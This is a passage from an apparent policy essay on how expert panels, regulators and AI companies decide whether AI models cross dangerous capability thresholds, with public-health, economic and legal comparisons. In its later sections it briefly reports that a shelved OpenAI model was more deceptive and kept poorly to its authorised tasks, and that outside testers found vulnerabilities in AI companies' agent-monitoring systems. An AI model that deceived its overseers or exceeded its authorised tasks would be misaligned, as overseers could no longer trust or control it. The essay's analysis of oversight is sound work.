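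In July 2025 one such panel discussed common antidepressants during pregnancy. Most of its ten members stressed the drugs' risks, and the president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the panel "alarmingly unbalanced". Most members of another panel that month, on hormone treatment for menopause, favoured the treatment. In November the FDA announced that it would remove the strongest warnings from the hormone products without consulting an advisory committee. Marty Makary, who led the agency, defended this by saying that formal committees were slow, expensive and often had conflicts of interest.

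A panel chosen for its views can still be right. Many gynaecologists had argued for years that the warning made no sense for low-dose vaginal oestrogen, and their college welcomed its removal from those products. But the public could learn very little from the panel's agreement, because the FDA could have predicted it from whom it had invited.

### What the Supreme Court decided about dismissal

The Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor* let Congress protect the members of some commissions from dismissal without cause. The Court ended most of that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, because keeping her was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The justices ruled six to three that the dismissal was lawful.

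Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president, so officials who use that power are the president's assistants, and the president can't be responsible for assistants he is unable to remove. Roberts concluded that the president can dismiss FTC members at will, because the agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them.

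The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. The NRC writes binding rules and grants licences, so it is almost certainly one of them. A federal AI panel that could order a company to stop training would probably be another, because it would be enforcing the law against a private company.

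The Court left two possible exceptions. It did not rule on bodies that exercise no executive power, which might include a panel that only gives advice. Even then, Congress would have to pass a law protecting the panel's members, and ACIP's members had no such protection. The other possible exception is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In a separate case decided the same day, the justices sided with one of its governors, Lisa Cook. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding protection for the governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the decision more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case. Neither reading would help a new AI agency much, since it would have no historical tradition.

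Congress can still write rules for how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that would need at least one vote from the minority party. Both rules stop an agency from acting on the wishes of one party. On an AI panel, though, the greater danger may be failing to act, and both rules make that more likely. The Senate could use a quorum rule against a president by refusing to confirm nominees, but a president could also use it against the panel by dismissing members or nominating nobody. The weapons safety board has already lost its quorum through vacancies alone.

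Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of practice and would create "chaos" for agencies and lower courts. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who was in the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known presidents would control them. The prospect of presidential control could make Congress more reluctant to give an AI panel the power to halt training.

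### Panels that many governments choose

No single government can dismiss the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to summarise research, without recommending policy. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people applied. Secretary-General António Guterres chose the 40, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2.

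The United States and Paraguay voted against the list. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said her country would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The charge of overreach seems overstated for a panel that can only write reports. The concern about influence is harder to dismiss, because states of every kind voted on the list. The American objection could matter more than the 117 votes in favor, because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States and the panel can't compel them to show it anything.

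The EU's scientific panel on AI has a more direct role. Under the AI Act, it can alert the European Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. This is close to declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold, although the Commission makes the decision. The Commission also selects the experts, up to 60 of them, for renewable two-year terms. It invited applications in the summer of 2025, and members must be independent of AI companies. After only two years, a member who wants a second term therefore needs the approval of the institution that receives the panel's alerts.

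Governments seem readier to give up control over a panel's membership when the panel has little power, though two panels are not much evidence.

A government can leave an international panel it cannot control. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. American scientists can still write chapters if universities or scientific societies get them nominated. But the US government gives up its place in the sessions that approve each summary. It also gives up its vote in elections for the chair, which it has used before, against Watson. The effect on the reports is hard to predict. American delegates were among the most active in the approval sessions, and they sometimes resisted wording that other large emitters wanted.

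### The case for political control

People who defend these powers start from the fact that nobody elected the experts, and they generally don't see themselves as attacking expertise. Voters can punish an official who makes a bad decision, or the president who chose him, but they can't punish anyone when an independent panel makes one. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The Court added that agencies free of the president often end up answering to Congress instead, so "independent" may only mean independent of the president. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomed the decision and stressed that it gives the same power to any president.

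Their other argument is that panels entrench one school of thought. Members recommend colleagues who share their assumptions, and fixed terms keep them in place after an election. When Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee, his department noted that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024. Because members serve four-year terms, the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Kennedy also called the committee a rubber stamp for new vaccines.

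Japan supports the defenders better than any recent American case, because elected lawmakers replaced regulators who had little reason to reform themselves. Congress's break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission also supports them. Watson's replacement does not weaken their argument either. Governments had created the IPCC and chose its chair in an open contest, and the new chair's reports were no milder. In each of these cases, the politicians acted openly and left a working body in place.

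The vaccine committee is a poor example for them. The complaint about the 2024 appointments is partly fair, because a new administration could reasonably want to appoint some members before 2028. But Kennedy replaced everyone at once, without the usual screening, and several of the new members shared his scepticism about vaccines. If the old committee represented one school of thought, so did the new one, and the judge considered its members less qualified.

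The weapons safety board fits the theory of accountability worst. Presidents of both parties left seats empty, and few voters can have noticed. Nobody overruled the board's experts or took responsibility for a different judgment. Accountability works only if people can see that someone made a decision, which is easier with a dismissal because it has a date and a signature.

Even when an official overrules an AI panel publicly, it can be hard for voters to punish the official in time. If the model turns out to be dangerous, they may find out years later, when the official has left office. They could still hold the official's party responsible, but that would not undo the harm.

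## How long expert bodies take to call a crossing

Delay is easier to measure than groupthink or capture, because the dates are usually public. An expert body can lose time convening the experts, gathering evidence, reaching agreement, or getting someone to act on its conclusion. A panel that takes a year may have spent eleven months waiting to be convened, and better voting rules would not have shortened that wait.

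### Four outbreaks

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an extraordinary event threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A committee of outside experts, convened for each outbreak, advises the director-general, who decides. No set number of cases triggers a declaration, so the committee has to judge the situation as a whole while the disease keeps spreading. This makes it the closest match to an AI panel in timing.

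| Outbreak | First official report | Committee first met | Emergency declared | Days from report to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

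In 2014 the committee took two days to decide, but 136 days passed before it met. Senior African staff raised the idea of an emergency on 4 June, CTV News reports, and six days later a memo warned the director-general that declaring one, or even convening a committee, could look like a "hostile act" to the affected countries. Officials also worried about those countries' economies and the pilgrimage to Mecca, according to CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. By the time the WHO declared an emergency, more than 1,000 people had died.

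A WHO spokeswoman denied that politics had played any part. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an outside group that reviewed WHO's response, called the delays "unjustifiable" and listed reluctance to challenge governments among the causes. It also blamed poor data, the small size of earlier Ebola outbreaks, and the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1 flu in 2009. An alarm that people regard as false can therefore delay the next real one, an effect that a simple comparison of the two errors leaves out.

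The COVID-19 committee met much sooner but could not agree. On 23 January 2020 China reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. Several members thought it too early for a declaration, which WHO (2020) describes as "restrictive and binary", and the committee asked for an intermediate level of alert. It offered to meet again in about ten days. A week later China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and the virus had passed from person to person in three other countries. This time the committee agreed, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020). (Infections probably didn't grow fourteenfold in that week, because testing was catching up.)

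An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic for WHO in 2021 thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January 2020. It also found that many countries did little in February, after the declaration. That month of inaction probably mattered more than the week lost to disagreement.

The mpox committee advised against declaring an emergency in June 2022 and still opposed one by nine to six in July, as Dawn's *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency* reports. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway. The Conversation (2022) notes that no director-general had bypassed the advisers in this way before.

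WHO's (2022) summary of the July meeting suggests that the two sides were partly answering different questions. Supporters said the mpox outbreak met all three parts of the legal definition. Opponents said that the disease was usually mild, that cases were levelling off in some countries, and that a declaration would stigmatise gay men and create unnecessary demand for vaccines. The last two points concern the effects of declaring an emergency, not whether one exists. An AI panel would risk the same confusion if it had to settle in a single vote whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether training should stop. Mpox cases peaked within weeks of the declaration, so both sides could claim to have been right.

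### An emergency declared before the committee met

In May 2026 Tedros became the first WHO director-general to declare an emergency before convening a committee. WHO (2026) gives the need for urgent action as the reason. WHO had heard on 5 May of unexplained deaths in north-eastern Congo. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* explains that the first laboratory test came back negative because it could detect only the Zaire species of Ebola virus. Ten days after the alert, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed a rarer species, Bundibugyo, in 8 of 13 samples. Tedros declared the emergency two days later. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been before the declaration, since contradicting a declaration already in force would have been awkward.

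Gathering evidence took ten of the twelve days, so a faster committee could have saved at most two days. A broader first test might have saved about a week.

The quick declaration did not contain the outbreak. By 1 July Congo had 1,460 confirmed cases and 452 deaths, according to *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*. *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* ranks the outbreak as the second-largest of Ebola disease since 1976. The virus had spread undetected for weeks in a region at war before the alert, and there was no approved vaccine. A declaration also does not compel anyone to act. Experts told PBS that the mpox emergency of 2024 had done little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to affected countries quickly.

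Uganda did better than Congo. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* measures Uganda's response against the "7-1-7" targets, which allow seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the first response. Uganda took six days to detect the outbreak, less than one to notify the authorities and two to complete the first response. It had 20 confirmed cases by 8 July, fewer than Congo, and most were imported, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two responses. But the separate targets are useful because a single deadline can't show which stage went wrong.

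### A tier above, when experts wanted one below

The COVID-19 committee and the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel both wanted an intermediate alert so that WHO could warn countries before it was ready to declare an emergency. When governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, they instead added a tier above the emergency declaration. The amendments entered into force in September 2025 (Burci 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*).

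The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) defines the new tier, a "pandemic emergency", as an international emergency that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four conditions. The disease must be spreading widely within several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, though a high risk of any of these is enough to meet that condition. The emergency must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government and society.

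The "high risk" wording lets experts act on a forecast. An AI threshold would need to allow this too if the aim is to act before any harm. The new tier doesn't directly help experts who think an ordinary emergency declaration is premature, though it may help them indirectly by making that declaration look less drastic. In 2026, for example, Tedros could declare an emergency and state in the same announcement that it was not a pandemic emergency.

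### A committee and a formula for recessions

Unlike WHO's committees, the committee that dates American recessions faces competition from a formula. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Its committee weighs income, employment, production and sales to find the month when the economy peaked.

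| Economy peaked | Committee announced it | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 months |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 months |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 months |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 months |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months |

The 2001 recession lasted eight months, and the committee did not announce that it had begun until the month it ended. According to the NBER, the committee did not identify that end until July 2003. The 2020 recession was over before the committee announced that it had begun.

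Part of the lag is unavoidable because economic statistics take time to compile, as the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* points out. Statisticians also revise them later. The rest is largely the committee's choice, since its job, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, is to maintain a chronology, which can be published late with little loss. The delay did little harm in 2008 because nobody needed the committee's permission to act. Congress had passed tax rebates in February, almost ten months before the committee announced the recession.

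In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster rule. It signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over three months is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. On the figures available at the time, the rule would have signalled a recession in spring 2008, roughly seven months before the committee announced one. In 2020 it signalled a recession a month before the committee's announcement.

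The rule fits every American recession since 1970, but Sahm had seen those recessions when she designed it. In August 2024 it gave a signal that was almost certainly false. Unemployment had averaged 4.13% over the three months to July (4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%), and the lowest such average in the previous year was 3.6%. The difference of 0.53 points was above the rule's threshold, yet the economy kept growing. Unemployment had risen partly because more people, including immigrants, were looking for work, and Sahm warned that this could make the rule give a false signal. She had designed the rule to trigger automatic payments to households, so under her plan the government would have made those payments even though no recession came.

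Bright-line triggers for AI could fail in the same way when something new moves the measured score. The 2024 signal was still useful because it made economists explain in public, within days, why they thought the number was wrong. A committee without a formula can stay silent for a year, and nobody can say it is late.

### The IPCC's timetable

The IPCC takes much longer. Its main assessments have come out five to eight years apart, and even its special report on 1.5°C of warming took almost three years from the governments' request to publication. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, but in October 2025 governments meeting in Lima again failed to agree on when its three main reports should appear. Many wanted them finished in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, objected that this would rush the work and leave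 too little time for researchers and officials in developing countries.

The objection has some merit, since a hurried report would probably rely more on well-funded institutions in rich countries. But delay also suits governments that don't want the findings to influence the review, and an outsider can't easily tell the two motives apart. A gap of several years between reports is less of a problem in climate science than in AI, because most of the last climate report's findings still hold when the next one appears.

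### Thirty days and four models

Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that pace, Google DeepMind would release about ten more models before even a body as quick as the recession committee was in 2020 gave its verdict on one.

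A more realistic deadline comes from a US executive order of June 2026, which calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If a panel used all 30 days for each model, a company releasing four models in seven weeks would have an average of 2.4 reviews open at once (30 × 4 ÷ 49). Three companies at the same pace would have about seven. A single panel of part-time experts could not manage that unless it reviewed closely related models together or gave a full review only to models clearly more capable than the last one reviewed.

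A panel newly formed for each model would struggle to decide within 30 days, even about one model. Federal advisory committees must normally give 15 days' public notice of a meeting, and the organisers would also have to find experts, check their finances and arrange access to confidential data. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel recommended a regularly updated list of already-cleared experts. A standing panel that followed a model's test results during training could probably decide within 30 days, since WHO's committees have usually advised within a day or two of meeting. A body that must negotiate an agreed text could not, but it could still define the thresholds and revise them every year or two.

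Even the fastest of these panels would start late if it began its review only when a model was released. A company can use a new model internally for weeks before the public sees it, and a model that speeds up AI research could do so during that time. For a threshold on speeding up AI research, the review would have to begin during training.

A slow review is less dangerous if the activity stops during the review, as at Tsuruga, than if it continues, as at Davis-Besse. But stopping by default makes every day of review expensive for the developer, and a company that releases a model every two weeks would press hard for shorter reviews.

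### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a panel puts the probability of a crossing at 20%, and a test due in a week will settle the question. If F is the harm a false alarm would do, and D is the harm of responding to a real crossing a week late, then acting now has an expected harm of 0.8 × F and waiting has an expected harm of 0.2 × D. The panel should wait if D is less than four times F. At a probability of 50%, it should wait only if D is less than F.

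This calculation assumes that the test will be conclusive, but the evidence often isn't, as with Anthropic's long laboratory trial. The deadline can also slip, as when TEPCO's final earthquake report moved from 2009 to 2016. The COVID-19 committee, by contrast, offered to return in about ten days and was back in seven. Waiting is easier to defend when the panel says in advance which result it is waiting for, when it is due and what the panel will do if it doesn't arrive.

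The argument against speed is that early evidence is often wrong. When Tedros declared the 2026 emergency, the case reports included one in Kinshasa, a city of many millions far from the outbreak. That patient later tested negative, and WHO had to correct its statement. The declaration stood because other evidence supported it. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains that two travellers with no apparent link had tested positive in Kampala within 24 hours, which would be unlikely if the outbreak in Congo were small. There were only ten confirmed cases, but they came from different places and supported the same conclusion. A fast AI panel would have a much weaker case if it relied only on one surprising test result.

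## How experts have judged AI capabilities so far

Most of the people who have decided whether an AI model crossed a capability threshold worked for the company that built it. Outside reviewers have checked some of these decisions, usually afterwards. The best-documented decision concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, one of its thresholds was whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had used automated tests to show that earlier models could not, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them, according to its *System Card* (2026). One test was to speed up a piece of code. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code run 300 times as fast, and Opus 4.6 made it run 427 times as fast with the help of experimental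 software. Because the tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

Anthropic asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, if engineers improved the tools and software around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Its published result was that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

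Anthropic had a reason to go back to these five, since some of their answers were inconsistent. For example, someone who doubts that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help could hardly expect it to replace a researcher. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied danger, which biases the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose eight of the 16 should answer "yes" and the other eight "no", but two people in each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. Eight people then say yes, six of them correctly. Checking only those eight removes the two mistaken yeses and leaves six, whereas checking everyone gives the correct count of eight.

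Anthropic called its conclusion that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought that models in the near future would very probably be able to cross it. It also prepared the report on sabotage risks that a crossing would have required, explaining that it did not want to rely solely on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The only other safeguard required at that threshold was a security standard that already covered Opus 4.6, so a missed crossing would have changed very little, which is probably the best feature of the procedure.

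Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it. The company found no sign that the model had dangerous goals and did not consider this use a significant risk. But a panel that gets its evidence from a company may increasingly get some of it from the model under review.

### METR's objections and Anthropic's reply

METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that relied on the survey (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The reviewers agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this.

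The lowest answer on the survey form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the probability at 40%, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic would have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. But if missing a threshold crossing is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a 10% probability is enough to justify acting. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

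METR treated the small sample as a minor issue, and the missing options do seem more serious. (If the 16 were a random sample and 17% of all staff thought the model met the threshold, a survey would still miss every one of them about one time in twenty.)

The wording may also have nudged respondents toward a reassuring answer. They were told that the survey was one of the main inputs in deciding whether a stricter safety level applied, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

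A more basic objection was that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone. If AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast even though all 16 respondents had truthfully answered "unlikely". METR also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

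Anthropic's reply is known only from METR's account of their correspondence. The company disclosed that one of the five people it had contacted never directly said that the threshold had not been met. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review:

| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | Anthropic's published result | METR's correction |
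|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer after follow-up | – | 0 | 1 |

METR dropped two complaints from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the count and clarify that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the tools. Its larger objections remained. Anthropic also sent examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

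METR accepted the conclusion largely because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of science. That evidence is useful, but a panel that has to decide before release can't have it.

Delay was the clearest problem in this case. METR received the supporting documents on 6 March and published its review on 8 May, about three months after the model came out. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

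Five dissenting answers became none in the published result, which suggests pressure toward consensus. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed people hard, so this is evidence about the outcome more than about anyone's motives. Groupthink is hard to find in a survey where almost a third of respondents first disagreed with the majority, and where an internal team was assigned to criticise the assessment.

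Anthropic chose whom to survey, though nobody appointed the respondents for political reasons. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This one included a wider range of staff, who gave more modest estimates of how much the model helped them. Either choice is defensible, because heavy users know a model best but may also do work that is unusually easy to automate. An official who wanted a particular answer could still move the result toward it by choosing which group to survey.

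Anthropic made this decision without an overseer, so regulatory capture could not have affected it. METR later published a review that included criticisms, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. This is some evidence that Anthropic had not captured METR, at least in this case.

### Biologists and an uneven trial

Anthropic also had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed its next threshold for biological weapons, and relied more on specialists to do so. More than a dozen virologists, immunologists and other experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. They generally found that it made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce original ideas. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, had one week for its own examination.

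In a separate trial, people used the model to write laboratory protocols, and experts counted the errors that would make each protocol fail. Anthropic would have worried if the average had fallen to 1.8 or below. The results look as though Opus 4.6 was less helpful than the model before it:

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
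| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |

But the more days a group had, the better it did, whichever model it used. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences in results. All three groups made far more than 1.8 critical errors, so the verdict didn't depend on the comparison between them. A later model could come much closer to the line, though, and an extra day might then change the verdict.

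### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on Opus 4.6, and they still have that power. On 24 February 2026, within three weeks of the survey's publication, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed the threshold from the entry-level researcher to whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic said it found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Version 3.1 then specified that progress meant AI systems' abilities, not researchers' productivity.

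The new threshold improves on the old one by covering the kind of acceleration that METR later said the survey missed. But Anthropic has little reason to work out when, or whether, one of its later models could replace an entry-level researcher, so the 16 respondents may never learn how good their judgment was.

Since version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The trust elects most of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. Under version 3.4, outside review is compulsory only when Anthropic has both concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and redacted so much that a reader of the public report could not meaningfully judge that conclusion.

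The rule protects against the wrong error, because it requires no outside check when Anthropic mistakenly decides that a model has not crossed the threshold. The trust could still ask for a review, but the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. METR nevertheless reviewed two sections of that report in October and November, with Anthropic's cooperation. Outside review therefore goes further in practice than the rule requires, but Anthropic could end it at any time.

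Anthropic's policy has fairly strict rules on who may review. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers and their managers can't own a stake in Anthropic, or be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there. Their organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income and reputation.

For now, outside reviewers usually see the report too late to stop the decision it covers. They receive it within a week of the board, after the two executives have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Their comments can still expose a mistake and perhaps prevent the next one. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier and may eventually require this. GovAI adds that Risk Reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

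OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold and recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders appoint the group's members and make the final decision, which a committee of the board can reverse. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold. Anthropic also took precautions with Opus 4.6 without settling whether the model had reached a threshold.

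In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

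OpenAI's decision to stop the release is good evidence that people inside a company can do this even when it sets the company back. It is weaker evidence about capability thresholds, because OpenAI objected to the model's behaviour, not its capability. Bad behaviour in a test is also easier to show than an ability that may or may not be there. The setback was probably a delay of weeks, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

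### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started, and that the company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

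Outside experts with access to AI companies' internal systems have already found problems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI. Someone who saw only published documents could hardly have found these weaknesses.

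In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too weak and too close to Anthropic to be relied on. Gyges says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

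Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude the closest relationships, such as partners and housemates, but not friends, former colleagues or people at the next desk. Japan's nuclear regulators showed how much influence a shared career can have. However, METR has openly criticised Anthropic's evidence and disagreed with the company about whether its models might have crossed a threshold, both of which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

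The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic invited METR and could withdraw the invitation, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away because their power comes from the law. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, among other things. Such a law would remove the objection if it also stopped companies from choosing and dismissing their own evaluators.

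Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The warning seems right, although Apollo evaluates AI models itself and would benefit from more such work. Access is also of limited use without the right expertise, as when an inspector at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant misread the warning signs.

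METR's right to publish seems to have grown during 2026. In the spring, Anthropic could veto a whole review. By November, it could only redact non-public information, and METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its own conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's conclusions did depend on it to a large extent. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This conflict is hard to avoid for a threshold about speeding up AI research, because the best evidence that a company has found a faster way to do research is often a description of the method.

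### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under their October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep some of its rights to OpenAI's research methods until then, or until 2030 if that came sooner.

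The panel would have had to make a holistic judgment, since no test measures "most economically valuable work". But verifying AGI too early would have cost Microsoft revenue, and verifying it too late would have kept OpenAI paying. Both companies would have had lawyers and a strong reason to find flaws in the other's evidence. On a safety panel, only the developer is in that position, because the people who would be harmed if the panel missed a dangerous capability mostly do not take part.

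The arrangement lasted six months. Under new terms announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a fixed total. That appears to leave the panel with nothing to decide. OpenAI and Microsoft apparently found it easier to stop anything from depending on the verdict than to agree on how to reach one. Anthropic also left open whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the line, but it kept the precaution by writing its sabotage report anyway.

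### A secret threshold and a voluntary accord

The US government now judges AI models too, but it has not published its standard. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up the voluntary framework under which companies give officials early access to their top models. According to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, the order also provides for classified benchmarking. Outsiders therefore can't tell how capable a model must be before the government gives it special attention.

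In September a coalition asked President Trump to release the framework, arguing in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) that the process for reviewing frontier models "must be public". The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information.

Publishing a test shows hostile governments which abilities American officials fear most, and lets a developer train its model to do badly on it. These are reasonable grounds for keeping the test questions secret, but not for keeping the public from knowing who makes the decision, what kinds of evidence they consider or how a company can appeal.

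Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Without a published standard, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials raised a false alarm and corrected it or found a real danger that Anthropic then fixed. As a result, other developers can't learn much from the episode, and nobody can use it to help build a record of how well the officials judge.

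In late September the president and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

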